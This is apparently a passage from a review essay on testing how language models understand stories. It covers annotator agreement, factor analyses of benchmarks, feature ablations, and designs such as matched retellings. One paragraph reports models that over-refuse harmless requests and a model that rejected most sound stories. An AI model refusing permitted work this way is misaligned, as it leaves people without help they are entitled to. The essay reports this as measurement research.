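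Agreement between annotators also depends heavily on how a cause is defined. *EventFull* (2024) tried two schemes. When annotators had to decide whether the first event made the second inevitable, they agreed poorly, with a kappa of about 0.2. They had trouble even with "He answered the phone because it rang", since a ringing phone doesn't make answering it inevitable. With the simpler scheme from Caselli and Vossen's corpus, kappa was 0.78.

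*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* sets a similarly strict standard for a "direct cause", which must produce its effect without anyone making a decision in between. A dropped phone can directly cause a cracked screen, and a message can do the same for a sinking feeling, but an event that leads to a deliberate action can only "enable" it. The instructions also rule out causal links between events and speech, on the grounds that a fire does not cause a spokesperson's statement. Taken literally, this rule would remove every link to or from Mara's accusation, and those links make up half of the boat story's network.

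High raw agreement can be misleading too. In van den Broek and colleagues' study, two judges agreed 91% of the time on whether a sentence that a student had added to a story was causally related to the sentence before it. But 86% of the added sentences were related, so two judges who used the labels at that rate would agree about 76% of the time by chance. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.63, which is respectable but far from perfect.

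Some disagreements about motives may be mostly about which label to use. *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories* (2018) found that when annotators chose different motives for a character, the motives were usually similar, such as "rest" and "serenity". For *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (2026), which is about real-world events, three annotators rated possible causes as strong, moderate or absent, and their agreement (alpha) was only 0.51. The task's organisers point out that an event can have several plausible causes of similar strength.

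*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) goes further and argues that causal links in a text have no correct answer, because readers impose them. This is too strong for the boat story, since a reader who thinks the neighbour took the boat has misread the ending. But a reader can doubt that the accusation drove him away without misreading the story. The studies of agreement use different texts and definitions, so we can't tell from them whether people disagree more about motives than about physical causes.

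## Do these abilities vary separately in models and in human readers?

Researchers don't yet know whether the abilities to understand perspective, revelation, order and causal structure vary separately in language models. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that disable parts of a model, where impairing its handling of one aspect of narrative has also impaired its handling of others. A model that does well on one general benchmark usually does well on the others, although most recent analyses also find smaller, more specific differences. These benchmarks don't test perspective or revelation separately, so they are only indirect evidence. In people, psychologists have disputed since the 1940s whether reading comprehension divides into subskills, and apart from vocabulary the proposed subskills have been very hard to tell apart.

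### What separate abilities would look like

Suppose one model gets 90% of questions about order right and 60% of questions about perspective, while another has the reverse scores. If the questions are reliable, a single "story comprehension" ability can't explain both results, because the model with more of it should do better on both tests. But if both models get 90% for order and 60% for perspective, the perspective questions may just be harder. A gap between two average scores is therefore not evidence of separate abilities unless the pattern of scores differs between models.

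The other kind of evidence comes from interventions that improve or impair one ability without affecting another. For example, Yang and colleagues found that reminding models to consider what each character knows made them much better at predicting what a character would do next. Unchanged answers about order would have suggested that the two abilities are separate, but the experiment had no questions about order.

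Separate abilities can still depend on each other. To work out what Mara knows when she accuses the neighbour, a reader has to realise that she finds the receipt later. The same reader could put the events in order without thinking about her knowledge. A reader who lost the ability to follow the order of events would therefore also get worse at tracking what characters know, though the reverse might not be true.

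Separate abilities can improve together, since larger models trained on more text usually get better at most things. A high correlation between two tests is therefore weaker evidence against separate abilities than it seems.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining the correlations among many tests by a few underlying dimensions, called factors. With one factor, g, the method treats each model's score on test *i* as the sum of two parts:

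score on test *i* = λᵢ × g + a part specific to test *i*

The loading λᵢ measures how closely scores on the test track the factor. If all scores are standardized, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings.

Suppose tests of order, cause and perspective have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor. The correlations should then be 0.72 between order and cause, 0.63 between order and perspective, and 0.56 between cause and perspective. The factor accounts for about 65% of the variation in scores, which is the average of the squared loadings. If many models took a larger set of tests, and the perspective tests all correlated with one another more strongly than their loadings predicted, the researcher would add a second factor.

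A factor can appear only if at least two tests share it, and in practice researchers want three or more. If only one test in a set covers perspective, anything distinctive about perspective is treated as specific to that test and can't be separated from the effects of odd wording and mistakes in the gold answers.

Unreliable tests cause a different problem. A test's reliability is the correlation one would expect between scores on two equivalent versions of it. Chance errors lower the correlation between two tests, so they can make one ability look like two. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

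correlation between abilities = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests correlate at 0.72 and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75, the estimated correlation between the abilities behind them is 0.72 / √(0.80 × 0.75), or about 0.93. This correction raises the estimate of shared variation from about 52% (0.72²) to about 86%.

The correction is accurate only if the reliability estimates are accurate. If the second test's reliability were 0.60 instead of 0.75, the result would be 1.04, which is impossible for a correlation. The correction also doesn't remove the effects of other things the tests have in common. Two tests that use the same passages and multiple-choice format may correlate partly because some models are better at that format.

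### Do reading tests for people divide into subskills?

In 1944 the psychologist Frederick Davis published an analysis of about 400 college freshmen's scores on nine reading skills. The skills included knowing what words mean, finding the main idea, drawing inferences, recognising tone and identifying the writer's purpose and point of view. Davis concluded that reading involved several distinct skills, the most important being word knowledge and reasoning. Two years later L. L. Thurstone, a pioneer of factor analysis, reanalysed the correlations between Davis's scores and found that a single factor was enough to explain them.

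They disagreed partly because they used different methods. Davis used principal component analysis, which divides up all the variation in the scores, whereas factor analysis divides up only the variation that tests share. Kearns (2025) draws the same distinction for language models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, noting that principal component analysis in effect assumes that tests have no errors or quirks of their own. A quirk of one test can therefore show up as a separate component.

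Davis tried again in 1968 with better tests of eight skills and about a thousand students in their last year of secondary school. This time he estimated what share of each skill could not be predicted from the other seven. That share was largest for knowledge of word meanings, followed by drawing inferences.

Other researchers soon reanalysed these data too. In 1972, Donald Spearritt found four statistically distinct skills: knowing word meanings, drawing inferences, recognising the writer's purpose and tone, and following the structure of a passage. But the last three were so highly correlated that he thought they might largely be one ability, reasoning while reading. Robert Thorndike found even less separation between the skills, with only word knowledge somewhat distinct.

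Of Davis's eight skills, recognising a writer's attitude and tone is the closest to perspective, and following the structure of a passage is the closest to order. The reanalyses therefore give some reason to expect that tests of perspective and order would be hard to separate in people. They give no direct evidence about revelation, because none of the skills involved noticing what an author had withheld. The high correlations may also reflect education, since people who read a lot practise all of these skills at once, whether or not the skills depend on the same mental processes.

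### Five things readers keep track of

A different line of research suggests that readers follow several kinds of information at once. In 1995 the psychologists Rolf Zwaan, Mark Langston and Arthur Graesser proposed the event-indexing model, in which a reader checks each new event against the current situation on five dimensions: time, space, cause, character and goals. In this model, the more dimensions on which an event breaks with the situation, the more effort it takes to fit in and the less closely it is linked to earlier events in memory.

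In the boat story, the discovery of the receipt happens months after the neighbour's departure and in another place. It involves Mara instead of the neighbour, and his leaving didn't cause it. The theory predicts that because of these changes, readers will slow down at the sentence about the discovery, even before they understand what the receipt means.

Zwaan and colleagues tested the theory by asking people to group verbs from a story they had read. People tended to group verbs whose events shared more of the five dimensions. In a related experiment from the same year, readers slowed down at breaks in time and cause, but when reading normally they did not slow down at breaks in space. So the dimensions can affect the same reader differently.

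This is evidence that readers track order and cause as distinct kinds of information. It doesn't show that some readers are good at one and bad at the other, which is what Davis was looking for. All five dimensions also belong to the story rather than the discourse. The character dimension concerns who takes part in an event, so it would be the same whether the reader saw the quarrel through Mara's eyes or the neighbour's. The theory has no dimension for what the narrator withholds.

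### One factor across 156 models

The strongest evidence for a general ability in models comes from Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They analysed scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis had collected for 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. They used parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that are stronger than those in random data of the same size. It kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variation in scores. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

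A model's scores on nine of these benchmarks predict its score on the tenth fairly well. This doesn't mean the model uses one process for everything, because the models differed in size, age and training, and newer, larger models tend to do better on all ten. Nearly any two reading tests would also correlate strongly among 156 people who ranged from beginning readers to professors of literature.

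Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests that psychologists use to examine specific mental functions. Models' average scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on 11 general benchmarks. But scores on the picture version of one test, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the general average. This version might measure a separate ability, but with at most ten models, the true correlation could easily be above 0.5.

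Another of their tests suggests that human subskills may not carry over to models. The player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see a list of them. Models always had the full list, but several still scored near zero on the hard picture version. Models had trouble using the information they were given, whereas people mainly had trouble remembering it. A story test built around the limits of human memory might therefore reveal differences among people that don't exist among models.

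### Studies that find more than one factor

Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which were chosen because language models had once done worse on them than people. Two of the tasks are related to story comprehension. In "Causal judgement", the model reads about a short situation and predicts how most people would answer a question about what caused something. In "Temporal sequences", it reads a list of what someone did during a day and works out when they could have gone somewhere else.

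Scores on the 19 tasks had an average pairwise correlation of 0.64. The highest correlation, 0.93, was between two tasks that involve looking up the properties of listed objects, and the lowest was 0.11. After Kearns subtracted the effect of model size, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on many others.

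Parallel analysis suggested keeping five factors. In the simplest version of the analysis, one of the five explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger language models tended to score higher on it. Kearns regards this factor as largely a stand-in for size, and proposes a statistical model that accounts for size and for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of the scale. In this statistical model, the three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

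But rescaling the scores, rather than accounting for size, split the dominant factor. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The rescaling gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale. On a task with four options, a rise from 90% to 95% counts more than two and a half times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. The way a researcher scales the scores can therefore affect whether a set of benchmarks appears to have one dominant factor.

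Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used the same public leaderboard as Kearns, so the two studies are not independent. They analysed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and compared six factor structures. They preferred one with a strong general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark. It predicted held-out answers better than a single factor did, with an AUC of 0.95 against 0.90. AUC is the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. A structure with six unrelated factors predicted answers equally well but was worse at explaining the correlations between questions.

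MuSR, one of the six benchmarks, consists of short narratives, including murder mysteries, with questions that take several steps of reasoning. After Hardy and colleagues removed the general factor, models set up to follow instructions tended to do better on what was specific to IFEval, a test of instruction-following, and worse on what was specific to MuSR. The researchers suggest that training a model to follow instructions may slightly harm more flexible reasoning.

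If so, reasoning about stories would be partly separate from general ability. But the MuSR result was much less stable than the IFEval one when they repeated the analysis with different samples of questions. The more flexible structures could also still fit well after they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so the benchmark labels explain only part of the variation that the general factor leaves unexplained. Because MuSR combines clues, motives and characters' beliefs, a factor for the whole benchmark can't show whether any of these is separate from the others.

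Many of the leaderboard's 4,000 entries are modified or merged versions of the same few models, so they provide far less evidence about separate abilities than 4,000 independent models would. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* by testing 65 distinct models on 163 tasks. Using a general factor and several other dimensions, they could predict a new model's scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted to within 7 percentage points on average, from its answers to only 16 questions. Predictions from a single dimension were less accurate, so the additional dimensions contain real information. However, Krumdick and colleagues chose the dimensions to make good predictions, and none of them has to correspond to an ability that a reader would recognise.

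*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight named factors, the most of the studies discussed here. Most of the reading and summarisation tasks fell under a single factor, with loadings from 0.79 to 0.88. These tasks included series of linked questions about a passage, single questions about encyclopaedia articles, and news summaries. At this level of detail, answering questions about a text and summarising it look like much the same ability.

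Two story-based tests were exceptions. QuALITY, which asks multiple-choice questions about long stories, and SQuALITY, which asks for summaries of stories, loaded most strongly on another factor. A set of mathematics problems also loaded on this factor, so it is not specific to fiction. Maimon and colleagues interpret it as precision, because all three tests reward exact answers. QuALITY's loading of 0.41 means that the factor accounts for only about 17% of the variance in its scores.

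The eight factors changed little when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models or any one task. But their method assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, so it cannot show whether models strong on one factor tend to be strong on the others. Two language models proposed names for the factors based on the tasks with the highest loadings. The name "Precision" therefore describes those tasks, and nobody has tested whether it explains what the models are doing.

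The studies found different numbers of factors, but they disagree less than this suggests. A strong general factor can exist alongside smaller, specific ones, and a set of ten broad benchmarks is unlikely to reveal the specific ones. None of the five studies has several tests of perspective or several of revelation, so neither ability could have appeared as a factor, even if models differed greatly in both.

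### Three tests of order, three small models

To demonstrate how NarraBench could work, Hamilton and colleagues ran three small open models on seven of the benchmarks they had matched to tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Benchmark | Gemma-3 12B | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character attributes | AustenAlike | 3.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Emotions | CULEMO | 41.0 | 100.0 | 28.5 |
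| Connections between characters | PhantomWiki | 17.8 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Plotline | StorySumm | 40.6 | 62.5 | 55.2 |
| Order | Test of Time | 3.8 | 1.2 | 31.8 |
| Order | TRAM | 67.0 | 0.0 | 59.5 |
| Order | TRAVELER | 54.0 | 19.0 | 61.0 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that performance varies across models and aspects of narrative, but some of the scores look like the result of scoring errors. GPT-OSS scored 0 on TRAM, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score well above 0. It also got every question about emotions right, on a test where the other two models scored 41% and 28.5%. GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the scoring program may have misread its output.

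The three tests of order also give sharply different results when GPT-OSS is left out. Gemma and Llama were within eight points of each other on TRAM and TRAVELER, but on Test of Time, Llama scored 31.8% and Gemma 3.8%. A difference in difficulty can't explain this, because a harder test should have lowered both scores. The tests seem to require different things. Gemma's scores on TRAM and Test of Time differ by more than 56 points, so a 56-point gap between a test of order and a test of perspective would not be enough to show that the model understands viewpoint better than order.

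Abbood and colleagues found a similar result in the small models they trained. Practice on one test's questions about time barely improved the models' performance on another's. To show that understanding the order of events is separate from understanding perspective, researchers first need several tests of order that give consistent results.

Three models are also far too few for factor analysis, because with only three scores per test, two unrelated tests can easily correlate above 0.9 by chance. And none of the trial's seven benchmarks tests perspective or revelation.

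### Disabling parts of a model

Researchers can damage a language model on purpose and see which scores fall. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, did this for ten abilities, including temporal reasoning, causal reasoning and recall of details from a passage. For each ability, they had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They used these questions to find the numerical weights in a model that mattered most for answering them, then set the top 1% or so of those weights to zero. Finally, they tested the damaged model on ten standard benchmarks and calculated how much of its advantage over guessing it had lost:

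impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing)

Almost every benchmark depended on several abilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, performance on the logical reasoning test LogiQA depended more on the weights for temporal and causal reasoning than on those for deduction. Removing the weights for temporal reasoning slightly improved the model's score on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, which is some evidence that the abilities are separable.

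The weights may be less specific to each ability than their labels suggest, though. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, removing the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered the score from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04. Removing those for recalling a passage lowered it even further, to 73.5%, an impact of 0.05. Both sets probably include weights the model needs for any problem written in words. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of each removal on standard benchmarks, not on their own questions for the other nine abilities, so their results don't show whether a model can lose temporal reasoning and keep causal reasoning.

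*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, the October 2026 study that used XStoryCloze, looked for parts of a model that respond to narrative. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a certain kind of text. They picked out features that were more active the more story-like a passage was, and sorted them into three groups:

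- *agency*, for characters who act and experience things;
- *event sequencing*, for how clearly the text organises events in time;
- *world building*, for how vividly it creates a place the reader can imagine.

They then disabled one group at a time and asked the model to write stories. Two other language models rated these stories from 1 to 5 on each of the three qualities. The table shows how far the average ratings fell.

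| Model and disabled features | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: 416 agency features | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: 414 event features | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: 381 world features | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B: 1,016 agency features | −2.48 | −1.96 | −1.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B: 549 event features | −1.19 | −1.55 | −0.92 |
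| Gemma 2 2B: 964 world features | −1.10 | −1.17 | −0.77 |

In both models, disabling the agency features harmed event sequencing more than disabling the event features did, which would not happen if the groups were fully separate. In Gemma this could be because the agency group was nearly twice as large, but in Llama the two groups were almost the same size. Disabling the world features had no special effect on world building in either model. The researchers claim only a "partial alignment" between the groups and what the models do.

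The ratings also hide some of the damage because they cannot fall below 1. Llama's stories normally averaged 4.05 for agency and 3.27 for event sequencing, so event sequencing had fewer points to lose. Disabling the agency features removed about 78% of the points above 1 for agency and 89% of those for event sequencing. By this measure, it harmed event sequencing at least as much as agency. Disabling the event features was more selective, removing 70% of the points above 1 for event sequencing but only 32% of those for agency.

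One explanation is that a sequence of events needs someone to act, while a character can be present even if little happens. The study's examples fit this. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama without its agency features wrote instructions. Without its event features, it wrote about a boy who has a flat tyre and wants to go to the park, but little happens to him. Llama may therefore have scored lower on event sequencing without its agency features simply because it had stopped writing stories. Its average ratings without those features were 1.67, 1.25 and 1.71, slightly below the 1.78, 1.49 and 1.96 it normally got when asked for an explanation.

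These ratings measure how a model writes, and a model could lose the ability to write a story without losing the ability to follow one. Agency, event sequencing and world building also don't match the four abilities well. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to revelation, and agency only partly overlaps with perspective, since a story can have a vivid main character and still be told from someone else's point of view.

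The researchers did test comprehension after disabling all three groups of features together, and compared the result with disabling the same number of features at random. Disabling the three groups lowered Llama's score by an extra 6.4 percentage points on choosing the right ending for a short English story, and by an extra 1.6 on CosmosQA, which asks about unstated causes and effects in personal blog posts. On elementary science questions, the difference was only 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that some of what a model uses for stories is separate from what it uses for other questions. The researchers would have had to disable the groups one at a time and ask questions about each to find out whether following order is separate from following causes.

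## Should each ability have its own test, and how could one be built?

Each ability should have its own test, as long as testers also keep some questions that need several abilities at once. Separate tests help locate a model's failures, and they stop a good score on plot questions from hiding a weakness elsewhere. The main objection is that the parts of a story depend on one another, so changing one often changes others. Testers can avoid much of this problem by retelling one story with a single change, supplying the answers to earlier steps, or measuring each ability in two formats. No existing test does this for all four abilities.

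### What one score can hide

Suppose a test has 90 questions about plot and 10 about perspective. A model that gets every plot question right and every perspective question wrong scores 90%. So does a model that gets 81 plot questions and 9 perspective questions right. The total score doesn't distinguish a model that cannot follow perspective from one that is equally good at both.

This mixture is plausible, since NarrativeQA has no category for perspective and most of its questions are about people, places and events. Memory of a famous book helps most with plot questions, so the most common questions are also the most likely to inflate a combined score.

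Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests had a similar problem. A model can do well on them by refusing nearly everything, so researchers built separate tests of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models with better refusal scores tended to have worse over-refusal scores. An average of the two would have hidden the trade-off. In Yang and colleagues' test of what characters know, Gemini 3 Pro similarly caught most of the flawed stories but also rejected most of the sound ones.

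Separate tests also make it easier to see which abilities nobody has tested. Researchers who see only a total score have no reason to ask whether anyone has tested curiosity. The empty rows in NarraBench became obvious only because Hamilton and colleagues had listed the abilities one by one.

### Can a tester change one thing at a time?

NarraBench assumes that testers can isolate each ability, and Hamilton and colleagues concede that this underplays how the parts of a narrative work together to create meaning. The experiments that disabled parts of models give some support to this concern, because damage aimed at one ability usually harmed others too.

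Two abilities can depend on each other and still be worth measuring separately. A doctor measures heart rate and blood pressure separately, although each affects the other. A tester only needs questions that vary the demand on one ability while keeping the demands on the others the same.

Testers also need separate scores to tell whether a model has trouble combining abilities. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about order and 80% of questions about what characters know. If its errors on the two are unrelated, it should get about 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the questions that need both. A score of 50% on those questions would suggest that it has trouble combining the two abilities.

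The boat story strengthens the objection, since a tester who tries to change only the perspective will probably change the revelation too. If the narrator follows the brother instead of Mara, the reader will likely learn about the sale at the start, because the brother knows about it.

Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* is a counterexample. Dr Sheppard, who narrates the whole novel in the first person, is the murderer. He knows this throughout but leaves the killing out of his account, so the reader finds out only near the end. Christie could have had him confess on the first page without changing the narrator or the viewpoint. The brother's version of the boat story could work the same way, with the brother watching from a window as his sister walks to the harbour and the narrator saying nothing about Sunday.

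The solution has limits. An attentive reader may sense that Sheppard is leaving something out, so a story like his also tests whether the reader trusts the narrator. And an author who stays strictly within Mara's knowledge can't disclose the sale before she learns of it. A viewpoint restricts what the author can reveal without fully determining it, so a tester can use only some combinations of perspective and revelation.

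### Shortcuts and missing stories

Narrow tasks are easier to game. If every question in a test of event order involves a flashback, a model can get a perfect score by always reversing the order of the text. Test designers can prevent this by including matching questions for which the trick gives the wrong answer, such as questions about the same events told in chronological order.

A task can also become so narrow that it no longer contains a story, like the lists of invented dates in *Test of Time*. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) gives a reason to avoid this. It examines whether models distinguish completed events from events in progress. For example, "The neighbour mended a net" implies that the repair was finished, but "The neighbour was mending a net", as in the boat story, does not.

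Models handled completed events well but did much worse than people at judging what followed from events in progress. Their answers also changed, in no consistent direction, depending on whether the event appeared in a story or by itself. A score on isolated sentences would therefore have been a poor guide to how the same model handled those sentences in a story. To isolate an ability, a tester should keep the story and change only the part that tests that ability.

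### Telling the same story twice

The most direct design is a matched retelling, a pair of texts that differ in one feature. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* uses 16 short narratives, each in two versions, one with a completed event and one with the same event in progress. Brewer and Lichtenstein's story about the bomb in the car is a much older example, and Yamin and colleagues did something similar by telling causal chains backwards.

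*LitVISTA* illustrates its theory with a small set of retellings. In the plainest version, Alice poisons a cup of coffee, Bob drinks it, and emergency treatment saves him. A second version starts with Bob drinking the coffee and reveals the poisoning last. Others keep the original order but add falling snow and jazz, or slow down the moment when the cup hits the floor.

The boat story could be retold in four ways, one for each ability.

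| Ability | Change to the story | Question | Original answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | The narrator follows a friend who is with Mara throughout and knows no more than she does | Through whose eyes do we see the quay? | Mara's | The friend's |
| Revelation | The narrator mentions early on that Mara's brother came home late on Sunday with a full wallet | Before the receipt turns up, is there a reason to suspect anyone besides the neighbour? | No | Yes |
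| Order | The narrator mentions that the neighbour left the village, then goes back to the accusation | Which does the text mention first? | The accusation | The departure |
| Causal structure | The narrator mentions that the neighbour had already arranged to move away that month | Would he have left without the accusation? | Probably not | Yes |

In each retelling, the answers to the other three questions should stay the same. The order retelling also needs a question about which event happened first. The accusation happened first in both versions, so a model that relies on the order of the text will wrongly change its answer.

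The friend is a better choice than the neighbour for the perspective retelling, because the neighbour knows that he didn't take the boat. A narrator who followed the neighbour's thoughts would either clear him at once or have to avoid the subject.

Some of the changes also make the text longer, and a model might react to the extra sentence rather than to what it reveals. The tester can check for this with a third version that adds a harmless detail of the same length, such as the brother coming home late on Sunday with a bad cough. If the model reports a reason to suspect somebody else in this version too, it probably treats any mention of the brother as a clue.

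Two scores are useful. The first is the share of changed questions that the model answers correctly in both versions. If there are two possible answers, guessing scores 25%, as in NoCha's pairs of claims. The second is the share of the other questions that the model still answers correctly after the retelling. If the second score is low, rewriting in general causes the model to make errors, so the first score is weak evidence of the ability being tested.

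Writing good pairs takes work. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 change a single event in a story, human annotators had to revise about 40% of the results. People should therefore answer every question about both versions before any model does. If a retelling meant to change only perspective also changes their answers about cause, the tester has altered more than perspective.

### Supplying the earlier steps

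Many questions require several steps, and an error in the first can cause errors in the rest. To work out what Mara knew when she accused the neighbour, a model has to find the relevant events, put them in order, and then decide which she had learned about. A tester can supply the events in the correct order and ask only what she knew. If the model still says she knew about the sale, the mistake is in the last step.

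*LitVISTA* shows how much difference this can make. Its texts are chapters from classic English fiction, and its gold answers give each event one of three roles:

- an *impulse* moves the plot to a new stage;
- a *resonance* adds detail to the current stage;
- a *pause* stops to dwell on a single moment or thought.

Each event also links to the event it depends on. In the boat story, Mara finding the empty mooring would be an impulse, and the neighbour mending his net would be a resonance linked to it.

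In the main experiment, the models received a chapter and a list of its events, and had to supply the roles and links. The table shows the F1 scores of six of the 27 models. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either is low. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Roles | Links | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
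| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The first row shows the best combined result and the last row shows the worst. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

The researchers then gave six models only the text, so the models had to find the events themselves. All six scored zero. *LitVISTA* attributes these scores to missed events and wrong positions, because a model had to give the exact character positions where each event word begins and ends.

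The zeros are therefore very weak evidence of how well the models understood the stories. In a published sample from *Tom Jones*, the first six events on GPT-5's list match gold events in word, role and link, and only the character positions differ. The gold positions are also suspicious, because all 15 starting positions are multiples of ten, which would almost never happen with real words in a text. Somebody may have rounded them for the sample, but if the same numbers were used for scoring, even a perfect reader would have failed.

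Supplying the events removed that obstacle, but the remaining scores also have problems. About 77% of the events in the test chapters are resonances. If the F1 for roles is an unweighted average over the three roles, a program that always answered "resonance" would score about 0.29, matching or beating ten of the 27 models. If the average is weighted by frequency, the same program would score about 0.67, higher than all 27.

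The links may also allow a shortcut. The prompt includes a worked example from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which 13 of the 17 links join an event to the one listed just before it. A model could copy this pattern and do well on any chapter with similar links, although only 3 of the 14 links in the *Tom Jones* sample fit it. This might explain how Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.80 on links but did no better on roles than the program that always answers "resonance". A tester could check by scoring a program that always links each event to the one listed before it.

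Supplied answers can also give away too much, as when Yamin and colleagues' prompt revealed that the events formed a single causal chain. A tester should supply only what the earlier step would have produced.

### When every answer is right

*Narrative World Model*, a 2026 study by researchers at the company PocketFM, comes closer to covering the four abilities. The researchers used five serialised books of 50 chapters each and wrote 176 questions that require evidence from at least two chapters. The questions fall into four families:

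| Family | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Focalization and knowledge | 52 | How does a side character's understanding of the twins' secret develop? |
| Order of revelation and of events | 47 | How does a confession in chapter 11 change the explanation of the heroine's childhood obesity given in chapter 1? |
| Dramatic shape | 41 | How does the governess's role reverse between chapters 3 and 9? |
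| Combination | 36 | How do chapters 7 and 8 make a roommate's remark about "fate" ironic? |

The second family tests revelation. Chapter 1 attributes the obesity to an accidental wrong prescription, but the confession reveals that it was sabotage. The combination example requires both revelation and knowledge, because the reader learns that somebody forced a student to swap rooms but the protagonist does not. However, the published examples from the first family are about what characters know or believe, so that family may not measure focalization in the sense of whose viewpoint the narrator takes.

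The researchers tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 176 questions with different evidence. It answered 158 correctly with passages selected by their own memory system, 150 with all the earlier chapters (typically about 80,000 tokens), and all 176 with only the chapters that contain the answer. Because the model stayed the same, its errors in the first two conditions must have come from missing evidence or from the difficulty of finding it in a long text. *LitVISTA* uses the same design when it supplies events, but this experiment locates the failure much more convincingly.

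The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Opus 4.8 also helped select the questions. GPT-5.5 wrote them, Opus 4.8 checked that the cited chapters supported the answers, and the researchers dropped or flagged any that failed. The set therefore favours questions that Opus 4.8 could already handle. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 175 right with the same chapters, so a high score doesn't depend on having checked the questions. But the selection may still have removed questions that any strong model would find hard.

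The scoring was also generous, because a program accepted any answer that contained at least half of the important words in the gold answer. In the gold answer to the question about the governess, she ends up begging the heroine to help save her son. An answer in which the heroine begs the governess would use nearly the same words and could have passed. The books and the 176 questions are private, so outsiders can't check how often such wrong answers were accepted.

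Many of the questions also include information that readers would otherwise have to work out. Anyone asked how the governess's role "reverses between chapters 3 and 9" learns from the question that it reverses and where to look. Noticing the reversal unprompted would be harder.

A perfect score in every family doesn't show that the model is equally good at all of them, because the questions may be too easy to reveal differences. There are also few questions in each family. By a common rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of questions), 36 correct answers out of 36 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%. For the family with 52 questions, the limit is about 6%.

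A ceiling also makes correlations useless. If every model gets everything right, the scores don't differ, so nobody can tell whether models that are better at perspective are also better at order. Similarly, Desai and colleagues excluded four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model was barely ahead of the median one.

Testers can keep scores from bunching near the maximum by asking less leading questions, stopping the text before a revelation, or including weaker models. Making the texts longer is a poor solution because it would lower scores mostly by making the evidence harder to find, a difficulty that supplying the chapters had removed.

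### Two abilities in two formats

The third design comes from psychology. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test score reflects both the trait it is meant to measure and the method used to measure it. In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings depended much more on who was doing the rating than on courtesy itself.

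To separate the two influences, researchers need at least two traits and two methods. For stories, the traits could be understanding of order and understanding of perspective, and the methods could be multiple-choice questions and written answers. That makes four tests, with six correlations between them. The table shows three possible sets of results, using invented numbers.

| Pair of tests | What they share | If the abilities are distinct | If there is one ability | If format dominates |
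|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, choice and written | Ability | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Perspective, choice and written | Ability | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Order and perspective, both choice | Format | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Order and perspective, both written | Format | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Order (choice) and perspective (written) | Neither | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Order (written) and perspective (choice) | Neither | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

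Campbell and Fiske proposed four checks for a table like this:

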